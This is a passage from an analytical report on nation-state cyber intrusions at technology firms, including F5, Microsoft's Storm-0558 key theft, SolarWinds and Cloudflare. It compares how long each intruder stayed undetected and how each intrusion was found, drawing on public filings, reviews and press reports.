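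In the filing, F5 wrote that it "learned" of the intrusion on 9 August 2025, but it did not identify who or what noticed first. On a call with investors in October, F5's chief executive spoke of "identifying the threat on August 9", which is no more specific. Reuters' *Cybersecurity firm F5 discloses nation-state hack, says operations unaffected* (2025) used the words "detected" and "discovered", which suggest that F5 caught the intruder itself, but the filing's wording also fits a notification from outside. The case therefore can't be counted as either an internal detection or an external notification.

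F5 gave no start date either. Claims Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, gives a fuller account from people who spoke anonymously about what F5 had told its customers. F5 declined to comment on that account.

| | F5's filing | Anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|
| First access | No date | Late 2023 |
| Way in | Not given | F5's own software, left vulnerable and exposed to the internet |
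| Intruder | A state, not named | Chinese state-backed hackers |
| Malware | Not given | BRICKSTORM |
| Discovery | 9 August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Who or what noticed first | Not given | Not given |

If "late 2023" means October to December, the dwell time was between 587 and 678 days. This would be one of the longest known intrusions at a technology firm, but the start date and the link to BRICKSTORM come only from the anonymous account. A Chinese official called the accusation against China groundless.

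According to the same account, the intruders broke in because F5's staff had not followed the security advice the company gives its customers. They then moved to F5's VMware systems, as they had at many of Mandiant's other clients. One person added that the intruders did almost nothing for more than a year, a tactic for outlasting the logs at companies that delete them after about a year.

The tactic makes sense but is difficult to confirm afterwards. If a firm keeps logs for a year and finds the intruder in August 2025, its oldest records date from August 2024. It would have no logs to show whether the intruder did nothing before then or copied files every night. Investigators may have had other evidence, such as backups or file dates. Without knowing what it was, one should be careful about accepting that the first year was quiet, because the intruders may have taken files that nobody can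 now identify.

F5 told the public about the intrusion 67 days after learning of it. The Justice Department had decided on 12 September that a delay was warranted. F5 has since worked with CrowdStrike to let customers run CrowdStrike's EDR directly on BIG-IP, and offers it free to eligible customers until October 2026, according to *Lessons we are learning from our security incident*. At least some of the lack of monitoring on appliances therefore comes from how manufacturers design and sell them, which manufacturers can change.

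### Are these the worst cases or only the ones found?

BRICKSTORM arguably shows state intruders at their most successful, because Google publicised the group behind it for being unusually good at hiding. The median dwell time for all espionage cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025 was 122 days, so it would be a mistake to plan as if every foreign spy stays for more than a year.

The same group has also come to light in much less than a year. On 29 August 2026 it exploited a zero-day in remote-support appliances made by BeyondTrust. Greig reports that BeyondTrust got its first hint 29 days later, on 27 September, when news of an attack on another manufacturer's appliances prompted it to check its own. Mandiant also warned the company, having found evidence of the attack while investigating a break-in. The 29 days measure how long BeyondTrust was unaware of the flaw, so they aren't a dwell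 time for any victim.

But a quick discovery in autumn 2026 is weak evidence that the group has become easier to catch, because a 393-day intrusion that began on the same day in August would not be discovered until late September 2027. The group also keeps returning to the same kind of target. Google's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits vSphere* (November 2026) describes it using another zero-day, this time in vCenter.

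The 393-day average also excludes intrusions that nobody has found. There may be many, because this group deleted its backdoor from some systems and used different files and addresses at each victim. Including them wouldn't necessarily raise the average, because some may have been short. For example, an intruder could have copied a firm's source code in three weeks, removed the backdoor and never returned.

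The 393-day figure is therefore a poor estimate of how long a state intruder typically stays in a technology firm, but it is good evidence that such firms can miss a capable intruder for a year. F5, which sells security products, said that a state intruder had long-term access to the systems where it develops them. The methods relied on appliances without EDR, reused administrator passwords and short-lived logs, all of which are common across the industry.

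The scans that followed Google's publication could help show how common these intrusions are. If many technology firms ran the rules over a year or more of backups and very few found anything, the known victims would look like exceptions. Finding an old copy at one firm in ten would mean the problem is far larger than Mandiant's caseload suggests. Google's experts expected the tools to reveal BRICKSTORM at scores of organisations within weeks, but the number of discoveries is hard to interpret without knowing how many firms searched.

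## Storm-0558: a government customer finds the breach at Microsoft

F5 has never said who first noticed its intruder. In an intrusion at Microsoft two years earlier, a customer raised the first alarm, and the date is on record. The main account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, set up in 2022, is a panel of US officials and private-sector experts that investigates major cyber incidents. It questioned 20 organisations for this review, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

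Microsoft gave the name Storm-0558 to the intruders, an espionage group with ties to the Chinese government, and renamed it Antique Typhoon in August 2024. Google linked at least one entity associated with the group to the 2009 break-in at Google and dozens of other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security firm RSA. Microsoft therefore had good reason to expect an attempt to steal its own keys.

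### One key for almost every mailbox

When someone signs in to email on the web, an identity service issues a token, a piece of data that confirms who they are. The service signs the token with a private key, and the mail system checks the signature with a matching public key. Anyone who holds the private key can forge tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

Storm-0558 held a private key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after the manual process led to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that had been active too long.

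The key should also have been useless against business and government accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the company began publishing its consumer and business keys in one place in 2018, and that its mail system started using this shared list in 2022. The mail system's developers wrongly assumed that a code library checked which kind of account each key was for. As a result, the key could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

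According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes the group kept its list of targets short to reduce the risk of detection.

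### What the State Department saw

Exchange Online can record a MailItemsAccessed event whenever someone accesses an item in a mailbox. The event includes an identifier for the application used. A forged token makes the intruder look like the mailbox's owner, but the identifier may be for an application that the owner's organisation never uses.

The State Department's security team had spent three years dealing with unusual access to its mailboxes. It used the log to list every application that accessed mail in its systems, which gave it a baseline of normal software. It then wrote its own alert rules to flag departures from that baseline, including one it called "Big Yellow Taxi".

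On 15 June 2023 the team detected anomalies in access to its mail, and the next day an analyst saw several Big Yellow Taxi alerts. An application that did not normally open mail at the department was doing so. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The team ranked the alert as moderate but still investigated, and it contacted Microsoft the same day. By Monday 19 June it had established that an intruder had been in six accounts, including those of staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing.

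The customer probably had no other way to detect the intrusion. CISA and the FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), published four weeks after the discovery, states that the two agencies knew of no other audit log or event that would have revealed the activity. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that CISA later imitated the intruders' method of downloading mail, though it could not forge a token without the stolen key. CISA concluded that the intruders could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed records. The log was therefore very hard to evade if the victim had it and someone was analysing it.

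CISA staff were already at the State Department on a routine threat hunt when the alerts came in, but the Board credits the discovery to the department's own team and detection rule. In the terms used for incident-response statistics, this single discovery was internal detection for the State Department and external notification for Microsoft.

### Who had the log, and who has it now

In June 2023 Microsoft supplied the log only with Purview Audit (Premium), which came with its top licences, G5 for government and E5 for business. CIO Dive says Microsoft charged a premium price for this enhanced logging, but the Board gives no figure. Few if any of the other victims had bought it. Buying it would not have been enough to find the breach, because few organisations analysed the log in detail. The log is large, and the Board thought smaller organisations would find it difficult to analyse.

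The Commerce Department did not have the licence for the premium log. Microsoft told it about the intrusion on 23 June and switched on the log, but this recorded only what happened from then on. Microsoft could not supply the earlier records because it had never collected them for the department. Microsoft first reported that the intruders took Commerce data on 21 June, and audit logs it provided later showed that they first gained access on 6 June. British victims had the same problem, so the NCSC struggled to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

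Lawmakers criticised Microsoft for charging extra for security logs. In July 2023, Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* promised standard customers detailed logs of email access at no extra cost and an increase in default log retention from 90 to 180 days. The rollout was to begin that September.

Microsoft extended log retention before it expanded the logs themselves. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quotes a security architect who expected standard customers to wait until September 2024 for MailItemsAccessed, the record that had exposed the breach. According to CISA, US federal agencies began to get the expanded logs in February 2024, whatever their licence. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) says the worldwide rollout ended in June 2024, about a year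 after the breach was discovered.

Far more organisations can now set up the kind of alert that the State Department used. Some still have to turn auditing on, since Microsoft's small-business and trial licences did not enable it by default when CISA wrote the playbook. CISA also declined to suggest alert thresholds, because what counts as unusual differs between organisations. Each customer still has to work out its own baseline, which took the State Department three years of experience.

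### How the other victims found out

Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, so those victims depended on the company for a warning. Microsoft sent text messages, emails and pop-up notices, but some recipients mistook them for spam. Congressman Don Bacon received an email asking him to change his password, thought it looked fraudulent, and changed the password without using the link. He learned of the intrusion from the FBI a month later. The FBI eventually arranged to notify every account owner it could identify.

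The intruders had rented a server in the United States, and on 21 June the government used a legal order to obtain a copy of its disk from the hosting company. The copy led to the discovery of one more compromised State Department mailbox, which the department had not found in its own records.

### How long the intruders were in

| Whose intrusion | First known access | Learned of it | Days | How |
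|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | 13 June | 15 June | 2 | Its own alert rule |
| Commerce Department | 6 June | 23 June | 17 | Microsoft |
| Microsoft (forged logins) | 15 May | 16 June | 32 | State Department |
| Microsoft (theft of the key) | Unknown | 26 June | Unknown | Investigation of the forged logins |

The State Department's two-day figure comes from what it told the FBI on 21 June, only days into its investigation, so the true figure may be higher. If it is roughly right, the department caught a skilled state intruder about as fast as anyone could hope to.

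The start date of 15 May is also doubtful. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, because Microsoft based the date on logs that it normally keeps for 30 days. A search on 16 June through 30 days of logs would reach back to about 17 May, so the published date may reflect the limit of the logs rather than the start of the intrusion.

Independent evidence supports 15 May as the start of access to mailboxes. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) lists the servers that the group used, and the first one dedicated to exploiting tokens appeared that day. But the list also includes relay servers first seen on 9 March. The group may have used these for something else until May, so they are consistent with earlier access to mailboxes but don't prove it.

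The Board and Microsoft give different dates for the end of the intrusion. The Board says Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June but discovered only on 26 June that the intruders were using it. Microsoft says it blocked tokens signed with the key from web access to enterprise mail on 27 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June, and blocked its use for affected consumer customers on 3 July. Microsoft's sequence makes more sense. It also fits the Board's statement that the group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, since 15 May to 24 June is only 40 days and 15 May to 27 June is 43. The six weeks are longer than the dwell time because they run until the intruders were removed.

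### Why Microsoft did not notice the forged logins

Microsoft's mail system accepted the forged tokens because their signatures were valid. It had no record of issued tokens to check them against, and no alarm for tokens that differed from the ones Microsoft's own software produced. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that such an alarm would likely have let Microsoft stop or detect the intrusion on its own.

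No Microsoft system signs business tokens with a consumer key, so any business token signed with one had to be a forgery. Microsoft used that pattern to find the intruders' activity across all its customers. The method worked even better after Microsoft invalidated the key, because only the intruders would still try to use it. Before 16 June, however, nobody at Microsoft had written a rule to look for this mismatch, which its engineers believed the software would reject.

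Microsoft took ten days after the warning to understand what was happening. Its investigators first assumed that the group was stealing genuine tokens from infected devices at the State Department. On Microsoft's advice, the NCSC spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' devices, especially iPhones and iPads, which turned out to be irrelevant. Analysts began to suspect forgery only when they could not match the intruders' access to any token in Microsoft's logs.

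Customers usually know their own habits better than their provider does, and the State Department knew which applications its staff used. This only partly excuses Microsoft for not finding the breach first, because Microsoft, unlike its customers, had the information needed to recognise a forged token.

### Would another cloud provider have caught it?

The Board asked the major American cloud providers how they protect their identity systems, and found that providers other than Microsoft had controls that could have blocked or detected this intrusion. Google tries to give every token a unique identifier and record it in a database, so that a forged token has no matching entry. Some providers put their own secret data into tokens and can raise an alarm when a token arrives without it, though the Board warns that an intruder might notice the data and copy it.

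A single stolen key would not have given access to mailboxes around the world under the designs used by Amazon's cloud service and Oracle. Amazon derives limited-scope signing keys for each user and signs each request so that the signature authorises only one action. Oracle gives every customer a separate pair of keys.

This is good evidence that Microsoft could have done better, since each measure the Board recommends was already in use at one or more major providers. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly the other providers would notice a state intruder. The Board relied on the companies' own descriptions of their defences and gives no example of one of them catching a forged token in a real attack. Google rebuilt its system after the 2009 break-in. The controls that raise an alarm do so when someone presents a forged token, which may be long after the key was stolen.

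### How the key was stolen

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, including an insider who copied it during its creation and an adversary with a quantum computer able to break the encryption. It assigned teams to each hypothesis to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. The work was still going on nine months later.

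In September 2023 Microsoft published an apparent explanation of how Storm-0558 got the key. It said that a system that signed consumer tokens had crashed in April 2021, and that the key was mistakenly included in the crash dump, a saved snapshot of the system's memory. By this account, staff then moved the dump to a less protected network for debugging, and Microsoft's scanners for stray passwords and keys did not detect the key in it. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer with access to that network. Microsoft had no record of the theft itself because it had already deleted the logs from that period under its retention policies.

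Microsoft never found a crash dump containing the key. It realised this soon after publishing its account and told the Board in November, but did not correct the account publicly until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions. It told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board reasonably disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw would have judged their own risk differently.

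Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021 through an engineer from Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had bought the year before. Microsoft believes that the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase, and that Microsoft then gave the engineer credentials to connect it. The group looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that the key leaked through operational errors and that the group took it using this engineer's account, but it has no direct evidence connecting the 2021 intrusion to the key.

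The possible dates for the theft are very far apart:

| If the group took the key | Time until Microsoft realised, on 26 June 2023 |
|---|---|
| When Microsoft created it, in 2016 | About 7 years |
| During the 2021 intrusion (April to August) | 22 to 27 months |
| Late in 2021 | 18 to 21 months |
| Just before the first known forged login | 6 weeks |

CISA's playbook dates the theft to "late in 2021" but gives no evidence, so the Board's "unknown" is the safer reading. The theft most plausibly happened during the 2021 intrusion. If it did, it went unnoticed for at least 22 months, more than 20 times as long as the 32 days for the forged logins.

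The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud providers log all access to their private keys and analyse those logs continuously, so that such a theft can be traced. It wants them to keep the records for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. For a key that worked from 2016 to 2023, that means about nine years of records.

### How Microsoft responded

Microsoft replaced its consumer signing keys and moved them to the more secure store it used for business keys. It isolated the signing systems further, added alerts for suspicious activity involving keys, and improved its scanning for keys stored in the wrong places. In November 2023 it announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative.

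The Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, also citing a separate Russian intrusion that the company disclosed in January 2024. It suggested that Microsoft consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until its security had substantially improved. But soon after publication, Board member Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024) that he had seen significant effort by the company to improve its basic security.

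The Board considered it an open question whether Storm-0558 had also taken other keys or sensitive data. Microsoft has since replaced all the consumer keys that were active at the time. This limits the damage if other keys were stolen, but neither the replacement nor better alerts can show whether anything else was taken before 2023.

### Noticing the theft and noticing the use

The State Department noticed someone using the stolen key, but as far as anyone knows, nobody had noticed the theft before the forged logins came to light. Microsoft inferred the theft from those logins and might still not know about it without them.

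That inference was possible because a signing key works only on systems that trust it. To read a mailbox, Storm-0558 had to send a forged token to Microsoft's servers, and each request could leave a record that a customer or Microsoft might check. A thief can use stolen source code or model weights without contacting the victim's servers again.

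## SolarWinds: a customer finds the breach after others miss it

Storm-0558 was discovered because it used the key it had stolen. The Russian intruders at SolarWinds also gave themselves away at other organisations, after SolarWinds had failed to notice them for almost two years. SolarWinds, based in Austin, Texas, makes Orion, software that IT departments use to monitor their networks and servers. The intruders hid a backdoor in Orion's updates, which thousands of customers downloaded. In December 2020 one of those customers, the American security firm FireEye, found the backdoor.

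The US and British governments attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise*.

### How the intruders altered Orion

Programmers write source code, and a build system turns it into the finished program that customers install. The intruders put a tool on SolarWinds' build system that inserted their backdoor as the system assembled Orion, so a programmer who reviewed the source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then added its digital signature, which customers' computers check to confirm that software comes from its maker.

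FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) explains why the backdoor, named SUNBURST by FireEye, was hard to notice. It stayed inactive for 12 to 14 days, so few people would have connected its activity with the update. It disabled some security products and did not run while certain others were present. It then encoded the name of the customer's network in a request to a domain the intruders controlled, and they picked their targets from these names. Its later traffic imitated that of a genuine Orion feature.

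Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an altered update, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders went on to hack fewer than 100 of them. At those organisations they stole passwords and signed in as staff, and they routinely deleted the backdoor once they had this access.

### At least 681 days inside SolarWinds

SolarWinds' first detailed timeline, *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021), puts the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019. The next month the intruders tested whether they could insert code into Orion without anyone noticing. They began adding SUNBURST on 20 February 2020, and customers received the altered versions of Orion between March and June. In June the intruders removed their code from the build system. SolarWinds did not know about the intrusion until FireEye told it on 12 December.

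By about May 2021, SolarWinds had found evidence that the intrusion began in January 2019 or earlier, at least nine months before the October test.

| Counting from | Days until 12 December 2020 |
|---|---|
| January 2019 (later findings) | 681 to 711 |
| September 2019 (first timeline) | 439 to 468 |
| 20 February 2020 (first SUNBURST build) | 296 |

The dwell time at SolarWinds was therefore at least 681 days. That is longer than the anonymous account of the F5 intrusion implies, and about eight months longer than SolarWinds believed a month after the discovery.

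SolarWinds doesn't know exactly when or how the intruders got in. It thinks they most likely exploited a zero-day in another company's product, guessed passwords or sent an employee a deceptive message. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sued SolarWinds over what the company had told investors, is more definite. Its *Amended Complaint 16 Feb 2024* (2024) alleges that the intruders used stolen credentials to sign in to the company's VPN from a device that SolarWinds did not manage, and that an engineer had warned about this weakness months earlier.

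These are allegations from one side of a lawsuit. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*). At that stage a judge decides whether the alleged facts would break the law if they were true, so the ruling did not settle what happened. The complaint is still useful because it quotes internal messages and sworn testimony.

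It alleges that the intruders switched off antivirus software and copied code and customer information without setting off the software meant to catch such leaks. They also took about 7 million emails from more than 70 employees, including IT and security staff. There were other hints in the first half of 2020, when attackers broke into at least nine companies that used SolarWinds products to run other firms' IT, entering the right password on the first attempt each time. SolarWinds staff wondered whether the passwords had come from a breach of their own systems but never found out. Ordinary criminals may have been responsible, since some of the attacks involved ransomware.

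### FireEye and the second phone

FireEye, which owned Mandiant at the time, investigated more than 1,000 break-ins for clients in 2020. Its staff needed a password and a code from their phones to connect to the company's network from outside.

In late November 2020, FireEye's security team received an alert that someone had registered a second phone to receive one employee's login codes. Mandia (2021) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that this happens often when a popular new phone comes out. The team checked anyway and found that the employee had not registered the phone, so someone else was using the account. r-dube, in *FireEye Breach Discovery*, collects press reports that the intruders already had the employee's username and password.

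FireEye put about 100 people on the investigation, and its own software had already been recording detailed evidence. The intruders had gone after particular people and documents with a combination of methods FireEye had not seen before. Mandia and his staff concluded that they were dealing with a foreign intelligence service. On 8 December FireEye announced the break-in and the theft of the tools it uses to test clients' defences. It still didn't know how the intruders had got in.

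After the announcement, the investigators followed up almost every lead they had left. The earliest trace of the intruders was on a server that ran Orion. Mandia said at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that FireEye's specialists then examined the Orion update, which he called "the last place you'd look for an intrusion." The update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them programs. The specialists converted the programs back into more than a million lines of human-readable instructions and found the backdoor among them.

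FireEye told SolarWinds about the breach on 12 December and published its findings the next day, along with rules that other organisations could use to search for SUNBURST. It also worked with Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy to trigger a feature in SUNBURST that stopped the code from running. This did not remove intruders who had already switched to using stolen passwords.

FireEye detected the breach internally, while SolarWinds was notified externally, by a customer. Most of the other victims were also notified externally. Mandia told Congress that they did not know of the breach until the police or a company such as FireEye or Microsoft informed them.

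FireEye has not published a start date for its own intrusion. Mandia said the intruders had been in its network for "several months", according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*. They were active for about three hours one day, then not again for a week. They came in through SUNBURST, which first reached customers in March 2020 and stayed inactive for at least 12 days, so they can't have started before about the middle of that month, and FireEye's dwell time was at most about 260 days. It was much shorter than SolarWinds' dwell time. But it may have been no shorter than the 122-day median for the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, even though FireEye was better equipped than almost any other firm to find such an intruder.

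### The Justice Department, spring 2020

The US Justice Department appears to have been the first customer to notice SUNBURST. The amended complaint calls this customer only "Agency A", but it quotes testimony in which Timothy Brown, SolarWinds' security chief, refers to the incident as "DOJ".

The agency installed Orion in May 2020 to try it before buying. During the trial the software contacted websites for no apparent reason, and in June the agency asked SolarWinds to investigate. SolarWinds traced the traffic to BusinessLayer, the Orion component that contained the backdoor. It was trying to send out information about the agency's network. According to SolarWinds, the agency and two outside security companies took part in the investigation, and none of them found the cause.

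Brown thought an attacker might already be in the agency's network, or that someone might be studying Orion to use it in larger attacks. Neither explanation required an intruder inside SolarWinds. His colleagues worried about an unknown flaw in Orion, and one wrote that there might be "other cases like this but unnoticed". But searching the source code for a mistake would not have found SUNBURST, which was never in it. The company gave the incident the lowest score on its severity scale, and Brown did not tell the chief executive.

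The intruders removed their code from the build system in the same month. They had access to SolarWinds email, so they may have read about the agency's report, but the timing could be a coincidence.

The Justice Department later said it learned of "previously unknown malicious activity" on 24 December 2020, after the campaign had become public. Fortune's *Justice Department email accounts compromised in SolarWinds cyberattack* (2021) reports that about 3% of the department's email accounts were compromised. The department had noticed the odd traffic in the spring, but this evidently did not lead it to the intruders in its email.

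### Volexity and the think tank

Volexity, which later investigated BRICKSTORM, encountered the same group at a US think tank. Vumetric's *Nation-state hackers breached US think tank thrice in a row* (2020) describes three break-ins between late 2019 and July 2020 by a group Volexity named Dark Halo. In one of them, the group got past the two-factor sign-in on the think tank's email. According to CISA, the group used a secret key it had stolen earlier to produce a cookie that the mail server accepted.

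The first break-in came before SUNBURST existed, so the group must have had another way in. It also changed its methods between break-ins, which made it harder to find a single explanation for all three. *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020) recounts that Volexity linked its cases to the altered updates only after FireEye's disclosure. The complaint describes only two customers that warned SolarWinds before December, a government agency and a security firm, so the company probably heard nothing about the think tank at the time.

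DomainTools, a company that tracks internet domains, quotes Volexity's finding that the group had stayed in some other victims' networks "undetected for several years".

### Palo Alto Networks, autumn 2020

Palo Alto Networks, another American security firm, stopped the intruders without realising who they were. On 29 September 2020 its Orion server looked up the address of an unfamiliar domain. Six days later the server made a second connection and downloaded a hacking tool, which the company's own security software blocked from running. Staff isolated the server, checked the rest of the network and told SolarWinds. They found no sign of data theft and thought the attack was an isolated incident.

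From the company's point of view, its defence had worked. With no damage to explain, it had much less reason to examine Orion in detail, as FireEye did two months later after an intruder got into FireEye's own network.

The amended complaint describes an unnamed "Cybersecurity Firm B" that reported a malicious download by Orion in October 2020. The details fit Palo Alto Networks, though this is an inference. SolarWinds employees saw at once that the case resembled the one at the government agency, because both involved BusinessLayer. On a 5 November call, the firm asked whether SolarWinds had seen Orion behave like this before. An employee said no, and during the call messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied."

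SolarWinds blamed a patch that the customer had not installed. The customer replied that the flaw seemed to be unknown and that SolarWinds should treat the incident as the work of an outside attacker. SolarWinds again gave the incident the lowest severity score, on the grounds that it affected only one customer.

If the allegation is accurate, the lie kept the security firm from learning of a second case, which would have given it a strong reason to examine Orion itself 37 days before FireEye called SolarWinds. When FireEye shared the code in December, Brown immediately recognised that it explained both earlier incidents.

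### Was the discovery luck?

Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate hearing in February 2021, asked whether the country would "still be in the dark" if FireEye had not detected the intruders and come forward. It might well have been. The alert about the second phone was routine, and a busier team might have closed it. The intruders might also have found a way to sign in without registering a phone. Even after the alert, FireEye could have expelled them and stopped investigating, since it had announced the theft before it knew about Orion. Instead, it put 100 experienced investigators on the problem, which few companies could have done.

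Microsoft and the intelligence agencies, which had the widest view of other people's networks, had not found the campaign either. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the senators that the company first heard of it from FireEye and could see the attacks only once they reached Microsoft customers' cloud accounts. The intruders ran the operation from servers in the United States, where the law restricts surveillance by intelligence agencies, and used different addresses for each victim. When FireEye asked Microsoft and the agencies about the addresses used against it, nobody had seen them before.

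Palo Alto Networks even had evidence from its customers. Its records of domain lookups contain requests to the SUNBURST domain from April to November 2020, with a peak in July. But nobody knew the domain mattered until someone had analyzed the backdoor.

Mandia disagreed when Senator Susan Collins asked him about it. He believed that investigators would have uncovered the campaign over time, because people had already noticed problems on several networks and only had to find the common cause. He said that government officials were not surprised by what he told them. His opinion deserves some weight, because a chief executive whose company has just made a famous discovery has little reason to say that someone else would have made it anyway.

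The earlier sightings support him. Between May and November 2020, the Justice Department, the think tank, Palo Alto Networks and FireEye each noticed the group's activity, but only one of these four sightings led to the backdoor's discovery. If each further sighting had the same one-in-four chance, the chance that the next four would all fail was (3/4)^4, or about 32%. At the same pace, those four would have taken until the middle of 2021. Four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but on these odds "sooner or later" could easily have meant another half a year or more.

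The odds could have been better or worse than that. SolarWinds staff had linked two of the incidents by October, so a third report might have forced a proper investigation. But there were fewer and fewer chances to detect the breach. The intruders had stopped adding SUNBURST to Orion in June, they were deleting it from networks where they had working passwords, and the lookups in Palo Alto Networks' records were declining. The altered files would have stayed on many customers' servers, but somebody would have needed a reason to examine them.

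The group would probably have been discovered eventually if it had kept using Orion to break into well-defended organisations. It made discovery more likely by attacking companies that specialise in detecting intrusions. FireEye found the breach in December 2020, though the timing owed a good deal to luck.

The discovery of the SolarWinds breach also didn't reveal everything the group was doing. CISA found that the group had sometimes got in by guessing passwords or using poorly protected administrator accounts. Senators at the hearing cited a Wall Street Journal report that about 30% of the victims had no connection with SolarWinds.

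### The theft that no customer could see

All four sightings happened on customers' networks and depended on the intruders using what they had gained at SolarWinds. Taking information from SolarWinds itself did not expose them. The company looked for evidence of the theft only because FireEye had called. It found that the intruders had created and moved files that probably contained source code for Orion and other products, but it could not recover the contents.

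By the October 2019 test, the intruders had been inside SolarWinds undetected for at least nine months. If they had copied the source code and left then, the updates would have contained no backdoor, and neither FireEye nor any other customer would have had anything to find.

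## State intrusions that technology firms found themselves

Unlike SolarWinds, FireEye found the intruder in its own network. Google, Kaspersky, Cloudflare and Microsoft have also each described a state intrusion that their own staff or tools noticed first. These accounts are good evidence that a well-staffed firm can catch a capable state group, but they are less reassuring about what the group had taken by then.

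### Google, December 2009

Google announced in *A new approach to China* (2010) that it had detected an attack from China on its internal systems in mid-December 2009. The intruders had stolen intellectual property, which Google did not describe. Google believed that they also wanted to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists and had largely failed. They reached two accounts and saw only subject lines and account details such as the creation date. The security firm McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora.

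Google gave no date for the first access, so the dwell time is unknown. Middleton, in *Operation Aurora*, writes that the wider campaign began in mid-2009. If Google was one of the first targets, the intruders could have had access for about six months, but nothing published shows that it was.

Google did not explain what revealed the intruders either. A book extract, Literary Hub's *Unmasking the Hackers and Cyber Spies Who Breached Google*, describes unusual blips on the company's screens that December, which staff could most easily blame on a disoriented intern. Heather Adkins, who ran the security team, recalled, "We weren't trained to think about spies." According to Google's *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*, the company rebuilt its security team and strategy only afterwards, so those improvements can't explain the discovery.

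While investigating, Google found that the same campaign had targeted at least 20 other large companies, and it began warning them. Stamos (2010), in *“Aurora” Response Recommendations*, says Google notified more than 30. Stamos worked for iSEC Partners, a security consultancy that investigated the campaign for several victims. Those victims all had company-wide antivirus software, but it prevented none of the break-ins.

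### Kaspersky, spring 2015

Kaspersky's *Duqu is back* (2015) recounts that the company, a Russian maker of antivirus software, found signs of an intrusion into its own network while testing an unreleased prototype for detecting targeted attacks. Zetter (2015) reports in *Kaspersky Finds New Nation-State Attack*, a WIRED article, that an engineer testing the product on a company server noticed unusual traffic and looked into it. Investigators then found a couple of dozen infected machines.

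Kaspersky named the malware Duqu 2.0 after Duqu, a spying program from 2011. The company was confident that a state was responsible but would not say which one. Zetter notes that researchers had long suspected Israel of creating the original Duqu.

The malware ran only in memory and erased its traces from the hard disk. Most infected machines had no direct contact with the intruders' servers, because a driver on another machine relayed their traffic. The malware also checked for more than a dozen antivirus products, including Kaspersky's, and adapted to evade whichever it found. The software Kaspersky was selling had evidently missed the intrusion, and only the unreleased product detected it.

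Kaspersky declined to say when the intrusion began. Zetter puts the start sometime in 2014, about two to 15 months before the company discovered it in early spring 2015. Eugene Kaspersky, the chief executive, admitted that it had lasted several months, according to eWeek's *Kaspersky Lab's Own Network Hit by Cyber-Attack*.

The intruders were after Kaspersky's investigations of other state groups and its newest technology, including the product that exposed them. They hid the stolen data inside blank image files, which made it hard for the company to tell how much they had taken. Kaspersky judged that none of the stolen data was critical to how its products work.

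The intruders soon realised that Kaspersky was looking for them. They wiped the mailbox and browsing history on the first employee computer they had infected, four hours before investigators identified it as the starting point. Kaspersky still had backups and logs of the machine.

Kaspersky searched its customers' data and found Duqu 2.0 at about a dozen of them. It also gave samples to the American security firm Symantec, which found more victims among its own customers, with some infections dating back to 2013. Kaspersky published technical traces of the malware so that anyone could check for it. These may have come too late for some victims, since Eugene Kaspersky thought it highly likely that the group had removed the evidence from other networks once it knew it was caught.

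On this evidence, it is hard to accept the argument in Kaspersky's *The Mystery of Duqu 2.0* that an attack on a leading security firm is almost certain to be discovered. A security firm that never found its intruder could not report the intrusion, and F5, which sells security products, had a state intruder in its systems for a long time.

### Cloudflare, November 2023

Cloudflare runs a global network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, gives the most detailed timeline for any of these firms.

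| Time in November 2023 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14th, 09:22 | Intruder starts trying stolen credentials |
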